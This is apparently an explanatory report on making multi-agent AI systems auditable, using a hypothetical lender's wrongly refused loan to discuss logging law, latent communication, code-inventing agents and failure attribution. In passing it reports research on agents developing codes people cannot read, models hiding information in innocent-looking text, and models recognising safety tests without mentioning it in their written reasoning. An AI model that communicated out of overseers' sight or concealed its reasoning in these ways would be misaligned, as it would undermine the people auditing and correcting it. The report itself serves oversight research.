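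The brief gives two main examples of harm from interaction. In one experiment, two models produced vulnerable software in under 3% of cases when used separately, but in 43% when used together. This gives limited support for shared records, because the experiment tested how an adversary could deliberately combine safe models. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 is closer to the lender's problem. Automated trading systems reacted to one another and temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no single system malfunctioned.

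Nugteren recommends that agents carry verifiable identifiers, so that other systems and investigators can establish which agents took part in an interaction. European standards bodies would develop these identifiers along with requirements for logging across providers. The records should be good enough to reconstruct a sequence of interactions after an incident, with more detail where the risk is greater. Buyers would get templates for specifying the logging they need, and the AI Office would develop procedures for joint investigations.

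From identifiers alone, an investigator could have learned that a second agent was involved and whom to ask about it. To explain the vendor's dropped remark, the investigator would also have needed the messages and some way of matching them to the right application. Common logging rules seem unlikely to be ready when the high-risk duties start in December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. Nugteren also wants pilots before any requirements become fixed.

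The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already addresses interacting agents through their models. It calls for the makers of the most powerful models to evaluate tendencies towards collusion, in which agents coordinate against other people's interests, and miscoordination, in which they fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. Its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. As Nugteren points out, testing a single model's tendencies cannot detect behaviour that arises only when models interact. The code's duties also fall on the model's maker, so they would not give the lender a record of the messages between its own agents.

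The European Commission and others take the opposing view that the Act's existing definitions suffice for agents. Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, similarly finds that the Act regulates agents at two levels, as models and as systems, though it leaves open when an agent is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues add that the legislature need not update a neutral definition whenever architectures change. They advise providers to start with an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, instead of classifying its architecture. A lender that did this would list both the vendor's agent and the applicant's assistant, whether they legally count as one system or several.

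This view is convincing on coverage. The definition covered the agents in all four arrangements, which differed in the agents' purpose and in who controlled them. Nugteren accepts much of this and welcomes the draft guidelines, but objects that they miss risks that arise between separately controlled agents when no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose.

How serious that gap is depends on whether contracts can fill it. A lender can negotiate access to its vendor's logs because it can buy its scoring agent elsewhere. But the maker of the applicant's assistant has no contract with the lender and no reason to share its records. One of Nugteren's proposals is for the Commission to consider adding agents above some threshold of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list, which could make Article 12's logging duty apply directly to a personal assistant. The drawback is that this would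 create detailed logs of many people's private affairs, most of which would have nothing to do with a loan.

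## What makes a channel between agents legible

Even if the lender, its vendor and the credit bureau joined their records into one trace, it would help only an investigator who could read it. "Readable" can refer to four properties of a recorded message, and a log can have some without the others. Whether the law requires any of them is a separate question.

### Four properties of a readable log

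*Capture* means that the log holds the contents of the message, not just a note that one agent wrote to another. *Decoding* means that someone can turn the stored data into symbols, such as letters and digits. *Understanding* means that a competent person, such as a credit officer, can tell what those symbols mean. *Faithfulness* means that this apparent meaning matches what the message caused the receiving agent to do.

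| Log entry | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the document reader sent 40 words at 10:42 | None of the four | Capture |
| The document reader's key-value cache, saved to disk | Capture | Decoding |
| The message "@L12gA", from an experiment described below | Capture and decoding | Understanding |
| The remark about unpaid leave at step 3 | Capture, decoding and understanding | Faithfulness |

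A message is faithful if it had the effect that its log entry suggests, whether or not it is true. The remark in the last row was true and clear but not faithful. Anyone who read it in the log would assume that the orchestrator had taken the unpaid leave into account, but the orchestrator requested a score as if the remark did not exist. The income of €2,060 in the case file was misleading but faithful, because the policy checker compared the repayments with that figure, as the entry suggests.

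Each property depends on the ones before it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) puts the conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning in a similar sequence, and treats the first unmet condition as the point where monitoring first failed. A channel is legible if its messages have the first three properties and a person can read them without the agents' help, even if the messages are unfaithful.

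A lender can usually log the text that passes between its own programs easily, but the reasoning behind a message is harder to capture. Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the vendor decides how much of this the customer sees. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, Anthropic's interface can return the reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all, and leaves it out by default for some models. OpenAI's returns only a summary and a count of the tokens used. A lender that rented its orchestrator's model from OpenAI could log the summary the orchestrator sent to the scoring agent at step 4, but not the orchestrator's full reasoning for omitting the leave.

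### How agents pass internal states to one another

When agents use latent communication, the data a lender could capture are numbers with no obvious decoding. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system in which agents exchange key-value caches. If the document reader and the orchestrator used it at step 3, the exchange would go roughly as follows.

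1. The document reader's model turns each token of the payslips into a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers and passes it through several dozen layers, each of which produces a hidden state.
2. In every layer, the model also computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter and then blends in their values. The cache stores these keys and values.
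3. A model that was writing text would now use its final hidden state to choose a word. LatentMAS feeds that hidden state back in as the next input instead, and repeats this up to 80 times. Since the model expects inputs that resemble words, LatentMAS first multiplies the hidden state *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, so that the next input is *hW*.
4. LatentMAS copies the document reader's cache, which now covers both the payslips and these wordless steps, and places it in front of the orchestrator's own cache in every layer.
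5. The orchestrator carries on from there. Only the last agent in the sequence produces text.

This is simplest when all the agents run the same model, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) tests only that case. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) connects different models by training a small network that converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's. A switch in each layer determines whether the receiver uses the addition.

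In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents send final-layer hidden states instead of caches. A trained adapter rescales these vectors, which are then placed between two markers in the receiver's input, where words would normally be. Without the adapter, the receiver's success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 70% to 4%, so even another language model could make almost no use of the vectors without training.

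### Why designers want it

Passing a cache between models can be much faster than passing text. Fu and colleagues timed a pair of small models on exam questions. With text, a question took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the first model to write an 80-token message. With a cache, it took 445 milliseconds. A hidden state can also include the alternatives to the word a model chose and how likely each was, which the written word leaves out.

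| System | Accuracy compared with text | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (Zou and colleagues) | 2.8% or 4.6% higher on average, depending on how the agents are arranged | 4 to 4.3 times as fast as text |
| Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues) | About 3.1% to 5.4% higher | 2.5 times as fast as text |
| Interlat (Du and colleagues) | 70.5% of household tasks completed, against 64.3% with a written plan | Up to 24 times as fast when compressed, compared with uncompressed vectors |

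These accuracy gains are smaller than the headline figures. The 14.6% in the abstract of the LatentMAS paper is the improvement over a single model working alone, and most of that comes from simply using several agents. On some benchmarks, LatentMAS did slightly worse than text. Interlat's advantage also shrinks to about three points against a single agent that Du and colleagues trained on full written plans. The experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about lending. The lender would probably value latent communication mainly for its speed. Without it, the lender would lose a few points of accuracy at most, but its agents might take several times as long.

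Liu recommends latent communication when agents are tightly coupled, share a model or use compatible ones, need to respond quickly, and exchange intermediate results that the user doesn't need to see. The lender's four agents fit that description fairly well. Liu prefers text when people must oversee the exchange or when it crosses organisations, and both conditions could also apply to a loan application.

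### How much storage the states need

Suppose the document reader sends a message of 500 tokens. At about four characters per token, the text takes up about 2 kilobytes. If the reader instead sends one vector of 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, the message takes up 500 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 4 megabytes, which is roughly 2,000 times as much.

A key-value cache is larger still, because it has entries for every layer. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, the cache for 500 tokens would take up about 74 megabytes. The cache also covers everything the sender has read, so a long bank statement would make it larger.

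Engineers have their own reasons to reduce these volumes. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions in a cache. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer, which would be about 2 megabytes in the example above. Du and colleagues compressed their messages to eight vectors, or about 64 kilobytes at 4,096 numbers each. With training, the receiver still completed 66% of familiar household tasks.

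Storage cost is a weak argument against capturing messages between agents. A lender with 100,000 applications a year could keep one 4-megabyte message for each on an ordinary laptop. It would also have to keep the exact version of the model that produced the messages, because the numbers in them have no meaning without it. This could be difficult if a vendor owned the model and later withdrew it.

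### Turning internal states back into words

The simplest way to decode a hidden state is to check which word the model would have produced from it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) applied this method to models that reason in vectors instead of text, and often found the correct reasoning steps among the resulting words. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that the method recovers only fragments. Its own system, trained with a built-in decoder, produced every expected intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, which would be a good result for a research tool but a poor one for an archive. Both papers study reasoning within one model, but LatentMAS passes much the same kind of vector between agents.

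Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode", in which each agent produces its latent steps and, separately, text from the same starting point. The next agent receives only the latent steps. In 100 maths problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. Zou and colleagues conclude that the text is a reliable probe. But the text shows what the agent would have written rather than what the latent message contains, and the text and the final answer could be right or wrong together simply because some problems are easier than others. In the lender's case, the debug text might mention the unpaid leave when it carried no weight in the cache, or omit it when it did.

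A more ambitious approach trains a model to describe internal states in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

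To check that the descriptions reflected something real, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one that suggested Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changing the rabbit to a mouse. They then converted the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

The descriptions are much more accurate about themes than details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims does not fall with further training. Using this method on a captured message, the lender might learn that a payslip was low because of an absence, but it could not trust the description to distinguish €2,060 from €2,600.

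The length of the descriptions is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that each vector needs a description of hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens each, describing all 500 vectors in the example would take 150,000 tokens, while the document reader could have written the message itself in 500. An investigator might accept that for one disputed refusal, but not for every application.

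*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer direct questions about internal states. These sound more convenient for an investigator, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models, rewording a question shifted their scores by up to ten percentage points, and the models confidently made up answers. The question itself gives such a model material for a made-up answer, so an investigator who suspected that unpaid leave was the problem and asked about it would be suggesting that answer.

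None of these methods makes latent communication fully legible, because in each case a person relies on a model, often a copy of the one under investigation, to report the message's content.

### Text that people cannot follow

Writing messages in text guarantees that people can decode them, but not that they will understand them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that one benefit of a shared language is that bystanders can read it. Agents that write only for each other don't need bystanders to understand them, and brevity can be more useful to them.

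In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a cooperative task. One agent could see the symptoms of a fictional alien, and the other had the instructions for treating it. Every character they sent used up one second. The agents wrote in English when they had 2,000 seconds per round, but developed codes when they had 150 seconds and a chance to confer between rounds. One pair running GPT-5.4 used "@L12gA" to mean that the first agent should sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

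Under these conditions, the messages scored about 1,700 on a measure of how surprising text is to a model of English, compared with 320 when the agents had plenty of time and did not confer. Different pairs invented different codes, even when they ran the same model. The agents had no monitor to evade, so the wish to save time was enough to make them invent codes.

This setting was extreme, and even the pairs that could confer failed most of the time under the tight limit. Two weaker open models never developed codes. Still, a lender that pays for every token and lets its agents keep shared notes creates a mild version of these conditions. A code could also outlast the agents that invented it. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent, the newcomer could often learn the code by studying earlier messages, and one of the weaker models managed this to some extent.

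Some designers want models to use compact codes. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) prompts models to invent their own for any content, without a fixed format.

A dictionary of the agents' code would help an investigator read the log. In the alien experiment, the agents settled their conventions in the discussions between rounds, so a log that included those discussions would contain most of the definitions. But conventions can change, so the investigator would need to know what a code meant on the day of the refusal. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) found senders that reassigned the same token sequence to different objects during a run, which confused the receiving agents as well. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues, mainly on theoretical grounds, that meanings also drift in ordinary language over long exchanges. Drift in English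 would be harder to spot than a code, because every message would still look normal.

### Whether a readable message is faithful

Most of the evidence on faithfulness concerns the reasoning that models write for themselves. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether each step in that reasoning was necessary for the final answer. In most of the general-purpose models it examined, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and it calls the rest decorative. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. Some of the tasks were easy, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and a strong model may not need to reason about those at all. An unnecessary step is therefore not always misleading, but it is poor evidence of why the model gave its answer.

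Written reasoning can also leave things out. Anthropic studied models during safety tests using descriptions of their internal states. These descriptions suggested that the models recognised tests more often than they mentioned in their written reasoning. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no independent record of what a model recognised. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs of recognition weakened when they made the tests more realistic, as they should if they are genuine.

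An agent that receives a text message has no access to the sender's internal states, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can also work out its answer internally, without using what it wrote. So if the orchestrator's summary is all that the scoring agent receives about the applicant's income, the log contains everything on that subject that could have affected the score. The scoring agent may still misread or ignore part of the summary, but the investigator knows what information the agent had.

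That advantage has limits. Research cited by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that badly designed training rewards can lead language models to hide information in innocent-looking text. A more ordinary problem is that text may be only part of the message. In *HyLaT* (2026), agents exchange both text and latent vectors, and an agent appears to draw on both when it writes its important outputs. The evidence is attention patterns, which show what a model gave weight to but do not prove what caused its output. If agents do use both, a log of the text alone would be readable but would omit part of what the agents communicated.

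Purely latent messages have their own faithfulness problem, because a vector may contain information that the receiver never uses. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that latent messages improved a small model's score on a maths benchmark by 15 points, but more than half of the improvement remained when they substituted messages about different problems. Much of the benefit therefore did not come from anything specific to the problem, so even a perfect translation of the messages would have given a false idea of how they helped.

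Du and colleagues obtained a different result with Interlat. When the receiver got messages from the wrong task, it did slightly worse than with no message, probably because they had trained it to respond differently to right and wrong messages. Faithfulness in a latent channel seems to depend heavily on how the developer trained the agents, and a log of the vectors would not show how that training was done.

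### Four channels compared

The lender uses free text, structured messages and shared memory, and could replace some of these with latent vectors.

| Channel | Capture | Decoding | Understanding | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text (steps 3 and 4) | Easy | Yes | Usually, unless the agents develop a code | Uncertain, since the receiver may ignore or misread the message |
| Fixed message schema (steps 6 and 7) | Easy | Yes | Yes, if the lender documents what each field means | Good if an ordinary program reads the fields, less certain if a language model does |
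| Shared memory (step 2) | Needs a record of every version and every read | Depends on what the agents store | Depends on what the agents store | Impossible to judge without knowing which version the receiver read |
| Latent vectors | Possible, but needs much more space | Partial, and only with a model's help | Themes more than details | Varies with how the developer trained the agents |

A fixed schema does best overall. If the policy checker is a simple program that divides repayments by income, a reader who knows the two figures and the limit knows exactly why the application failed. But if the schema had no field for unpaid leave, a lender that used only structured messages would still have refused the application by mistake, even though its record would have been perfectly legible. Fu and colleagues regard rigid templates as insufficient for open-ended collaboration. The lender could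 add a free-text field for anything unusual, but a language model would then have to interpret it and might ignore it, as the orchestrator did.

Shared memory can seem more legible than it is. Suppose that, a minute after the policy checker ran, the document reader had corrected the income to €2,600. Anyone who opened the case file later would see the correct figure, which the policy checker had never read, next to a failed check and be unable to explain the refusal.

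If the document reader sent its cache as latent vectors and also wrote down the important facts, the lender would still have the same difficulty as with HyLaT. The log would contain a clear sentence about unpaid leave, but nobody could tell from it whether the orchestrator had acted on the sentence or the cache. This compromise would also give up some of the speed, because writing is the slow part.

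## What a log must contain to show which agent caused an outcome

Suppose the lender has kept a complete, readable trace of the refused application, with all seven steps in order. The order alone does not show what caused the refusal. The scoring agent produced a credit score just before the policy checker ran, but the score did not affect the outcome. The application failed because repayments were too large a share of income, and that result depended on the income figure the document reader had produced much earlier.

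Attribution, or establishing which agent or step caused an outcome, is harder with agents than with ordinary software because each agent makes a new decision about whatever it receives. The document reader could influence the refusal by two routes. Its figure of €2,060 went from the case file into the policy checker's calculation, with no other agent's judgement in between. Its remark about unpaid leave could affect the refusal only through the orchestrator, which might have passed it on but didn't. Mahale splits a step's effect into a direct part, which remains even if every later step acts as it originally did, and a mediated part, which comes from changing what later steps do.

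### Running the system again with one step changed

An investigator who still has the system can change a step and see whether the outcome changes. The method in Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) keeps everything before the step as it was, lets the agent choose again, and runs the system to the end many times. Mahale shows how this can go wrong with a deliberately simple chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

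1. An idle step picks 0 or 1 at random, and nothing uses the result.
2. A retrieval, which stands for looking up a fact, also picks 0 or 1 at random.
3. Another idle step picks 0 or 1 at random, again to no effect.
4. An executing step copies the retrieval's value with probability *q* = 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is *y* = *w* × retrieval + (1 − *w*) × executing step, with *w* = 0.5, so half of the retrieval's influence is direct and half passes through the executing step. In the run Mahale analyses, the retrieval and the executing step both produced 1, so *y* = 1.

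Suppose the investigator redraws the first idle step and then every step after it. The retrieval becomes a coin toss again, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the idle step scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval itself also makes it a coin toss, so it scores −0.50 too. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal on every run of the chain, so repeating the test can't distinguish a step that affects nothing from the one that decides the outcome.

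The idle step and the retrieval get different scores if the later steps reuse the random numbers from the original run. Redrawing the idle step then leaves the retrieval at 1, so the outcome doesn't change and the idle step scores 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time, and the executing step copies it, so the outcome again averages 0.5.

| Step | Score if later steps choose afresh | Score if later steps reuse the original randomness | Direct part |
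|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Executing step | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The exception is about one run in ten, in which the executing step reverses the retrieval. The executing step is 0 when the retrieval is 1 and 1 when the retrieval is 0, so *y* is 0.5 either way. Redrawing the retrieval cannot change the outcome, so the retrieval scores exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. Its effect through the executing step cancels the direct effect, and more reruns would not help. Exact cancellation requires the two routes to have equal weight, and Mahale found none at other values of *w*. Partial cancellation seems likelier in practice. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that supports approving an application but also prompts a later checking step to raise a flag.

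A step can also score zero because its output cannot vary. If the lender's policy checker is a fixed rule, it returns the same answer every time the investigator redraws it, so it scores zero even if the rule determined the outcome. Mahale describes such a zero as the absence of a measurement, and recommends reading each score alongside how often the redrawn step changed.

Even when the scores are correct, which step is held responsible depends on the question the investigator is asking. Shah looks for the last step at which a new decision could still have rescued the run. In 60 runs of the chain, this rule picked the executing step every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect under reused randomness in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because one identifies where the outcome became inevitable and the other identifies whose action made the difference. For failures that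 need two steps together, such as a low income figure and a missing explanation, Shah averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps (the Shapley value). This would split the blame equally between two steps that were both necessary.

All of this evidence comes from artificial chains. Mahale planned a test on a live system to compare the true causes of decisions with signals that monitoring tools already use, such as how long a step took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action. The test did not take place because no live regulated system was available, so this work does not show whether the steps that stand out in an ordinary monitoring tool are the ones that caused the decisions.

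### Four levels of record

Mahale turns the analysis into a specification with four cumulative levels.

| Level | What the record allows | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | Counting refusals and noticing a sudden rise |
| L1 | Recovering the steps behind one decision, in order | Seeing the remark at step 3 and the summary without it at step 4 |
| L2 | Rerunning one step while holding the rest of the randomness fixed | Testing whether a different summary would have changed the refusal |
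| L3 | Defending the result against a challenge | Showing how uncertain the result is, with records from every firm involved |

L0 corresponds to what the AI Act's documentation and logging articles require. Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already deliver L1, and finds no provision that requires L2. The Act does require an inquiry into causes in one place, Article 73(6). A provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article does not specify which records the investigation should use.

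Four of the specification's twelve requirements apply most directly to the channels between agents. L1 requires linked identifiers, so every step must record which trace it belongs to, its position in that trace, and the step whose output it used. L1 also requires the inputs and outputs of every step, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the contents stored elsewhere. L2 adds a record of the randomness, and L3 adds a join key, a shared reference that lets several firms match their parts of the same trace.

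Linked identifiers, such as a join key, add very little data to a log. Inputs and outputs take up more space as the number of cases grows. A provider cannot introduce a join key unless its vendors use it too.

Recording the randomness is the least familiar requirement. A language model picks each token by drawing a random number and comparing it with the probabilities of the possible tokens. Mahale wants every draw to come from a recorded key that depends only on the trace, the step and the rerun number, so that an investigator can repeat it. This adds no overhead if designers plan for it, but they can't add it afterwards.

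The key alone may not be enough, because changing a message also changes the receiving agent's probabilities, and the same random number can then pick a different token. Mahale simulated this with two sets of probabilities that differed by 18%. The best method made the original and the rerun agree on 82% of draws, but it needs a record of the probabilities, the most demanding of the twelve requirements. Reusing the random number made them agree on between 0.4% and 63% of draws, and agreement was lowest with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size real models use.

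A lender that rents its model might not be able to repeat a run. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, even with random token selection switched off, because server load affected the calculation. The lender would also have to stop a replayed orchestrator from sending the applicant a second refusal, so the specification requires each tool to declare whether it affects the outside world.

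No provider has tried to meet these requirements, and Mahale's cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The specification is best viewed as a list of what a causal test needs. A firm could reasonably decide that L2 is worth the effort only for its most consequential decisions.

### Finding the cause by reading the log

In most research on attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run, without replaying the run, and tries to name the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, so some of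 the answers used to grade models are open to dispute.

Zhang and colleagues report that their best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. Mahale does not rely on this headline result, because it averages four results and appears only in the abstract. The two figures also come from different methods. Given the whole log at once, the model identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only about 9%, which is worse than guessing. Given the log one step at a time, it identified the step in 14.2% of cases but the agent in only 32%. In half of the tests, the model was also given the correct answer to the original task, which someone investigating a disputed loan would often lack.

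Results have since improved considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) traces how an error spreads between steps without assuming that two steps are connected just because one follows the other. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses records of handoffs to choose which steps the model examines closely. The table combines the two parts of the Who&When benchmark.

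| Work | Did the model know the correct answer? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2%, with a different method |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 69% | 45% |
| Guo and colleagues | No | 64% | 47% |
| Luo and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 70% | 46% |

The identified step is still wrong more often than right. The strongest models of late 2026, which none of these experiments used, might do better, although Luo and colleagues got almost the same step accuracy from the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash as from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The length of the log matters more than the choice of model. On a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, their method found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time. The lender's seven-step log is closer in length to the shorter logs in Who&When, on which Guo and colleagues found the right step 54%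 of the time.

Much higher scores have been reported on an easier task. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The labels therefore have a sound causal basis, and Guo and colleagues found the right step in 81% of cases for one of the benchmark's systems. However, inserted errors may stand out from the surrounding text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall because it did better on inserted errors, though it did worse on the natural errors a lender would face.

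These methods are more useful for monitoring than for individual complaints. In one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods identified the agent that failed most often, despite many mistakes on single cases. A lender could use such a method to decide which agent to fix first, but it would be unreliable for telling an applicant what went wrong.

### What each agent received and what its job was

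Many logs record what agents write but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 failures with fuller records, including each agent's complete input, its instructions and the design of the system. With these records, a model identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Removing the inputs lowered these figures to 56% and 19%, and also removing the instructions and design lowered them to 54% and 17%. Being able to rerun the system added only about one percentage point for agents and three for steps, though the reruns were simpler than those Mahale has in mind.

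At step 4 of the loan application, a log of outputs would show only that the orchestrator's summary did not mention the unpaid leave. The orchestrator might have received the remark about the leave and omitted it, or the surrounding software might have cut the remark from a long input before it reached the model. Only a record of the model's input could show whether the agent or the software was at fault.

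An investigator would also need to know what each agent was supposed to do, because the same seven messages support blaming either the document reader or the orchestrator. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the document reader could be to blame, because the earliest correction that would have led to an approval was to write €2,600 into the case file at step 2. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the mistake and failed to, so they would blame the orchestrator if the lender had instructed it to look out for unusual circumstances.

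*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* similarly argues that an ordinary log shows that an agent acted, but not why it had the authority to act, since the reasons are often in prompts that the system discards after the task. When one decision is spread over several agents, which the paper calls "decision diffusion", no single log is complete. A fixed set of rules automatically produces five of the six kinds of evidence an investigator might want, while a multi-agent system produces none.

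Under the proposed remedy, every agent would record the task it received, the rules and limits it checked, the tasks it passed on and its output, with identifiers that link each task to the one it came from. Agents would not have to disclose their full private reasoning. Because an agent's stated reasons may not reflect its actual reasoning, the paper recommends that firms back them up with independent evidence, such as an automatic check that a limit was applied.

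Without such links, the lender could still match most entries by time and content, because it built its agents itself. The paper's claim that attribution would be "structurally impossible" is therefore too strong for the lender. It is more plausible for a system in which several firms handle thousands of similar applications an hour. The proposal is a theoretical analysis, and nobody has yet shown that the extra records improve attribution as much as it suggests.

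### The entries needed for the refused loan

For the lender's four agents, these arguments lead to a fairly short list.

| Entry | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The application's identifier, and a link from each step to the outputs it used | Did the scoring agent see the remark or only the summary? |
| The full input and output of each agent, including the version of the case file it read | Was the remark in the orchestrator's input, and which income did the policy checker use? |
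| Each agent's instructions at the time | Was the orchestrator supposed to pass on unusual circumstances? |
| The model versions, software settings and keys to the random draws | Would a different summary have led to an approval? |
| A case reference shared with the credit bureau and any vendor | Did another firm's system lose or change something? |

Readable messages are not enough to answer these questions. The application might have failed even if the orchestrator had passed the remark on, because the scoring agent's message to the policy checker had no field for unpaid leave, and the policy checker took the income figure from the case file. In that case the fault would lie with the figure at step 2 or with the design of the messages, although someone reading the trace would naturally blame the orchestrator for dropping the remark. An investigator could establish where the fault lay only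 by rerunning the later steps or by knowing exactly how they worked.

The messages don't strictly have to be readable, either. Mahale's specification calls for inputs and outputs but doesn't require them to be text, so a stored key-value cache could satisfy it. An investigator could replace the cache that the document reader sent, run the rest of the system, and see whether the refusal changed, all without understanding the cache's contents. Redrawing the message would not work with a design like LatentMAS. Its agents pass on internal states without choosing words at random, so a redrawn message would be identical and would score zero. The investigator would have to substitute a different message, and the result would depend on which one they chose.

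Reading the messages in a log still helps when the links between steps are known. Guo and colleagues found that adding those links to the log improved a model's accuracy on only some benchmarks. Checking whether each agent had used its information properly added a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four benchmarks they examined. In one of their examples, a program correctly reported Braintree and Honolulu as the answer to a question about presidents' birthplaces, and the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Those two messages are enough to reveal the error, but finding it requires understanding what both of them mean.

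A person without access to the running system, probably including an applicant's lawyer and possibly a supervisor, can do almost nothing but read the log. A successful replay could show, through a change in the outcome, that the refusal depended on what the orchestrator sent at step 4, but not what was wrong with that message. To conclude that the orchestrator had left out the unpaid leave, someone would still have to read what it received and compare that with what it wrote.

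## What bank model-risk guidance expects of agent records

Banks relied on chains of calculations long before they had agents, and their supervisors, worried about what happened when one calculation fed another, issued guidance on model risk. The main American text, first issued in 2011, defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". A model that works correctly can therefore still cause harm if its output is misused. The refused loan application was closer to misuse than to error, because the policy checker treated an accurate figure from one payslip as the applicant's usual pay.

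### How guidance influences banks

American bank supervisors send examiners to review how a bank manages its risks. Examiners can raise concerns with management without first showing that the bank broke a law, so a bank will usually prepare any document it expects them to ask for. This gives guidance considerable influence over how banks design their systems.

The legal status of the 2011 guidance was disputed. GAO, the congressional watchdog, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new federal rules. That decision concerned Congress's powers and did not make the guidance enforceable against banks.

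The agencies have since tried to weaken the link between guidance and examinations, most clearly by promising in 2026 not to criticise banks for departing from the new text. Some commentators still expect examiners to ask about agents. One opinion article in American Banker advises banks to be able to name the person accountable for every agent in their critical business processes. That would require only a list of agents, not a record of their messages. Another article there argues that contracts with model vendors may protect a bank's data, but that examiners also care how a model's outputs shape decisions. These are predictions rather than evidence of what examiners have done.

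### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is the FDIC's copy of the text, which the agency adopted in 2017 with only technical changes.

The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Every model had three components: one supplied data and assumptions, one processed them into estimates, and one turned the estimates into useful business information.

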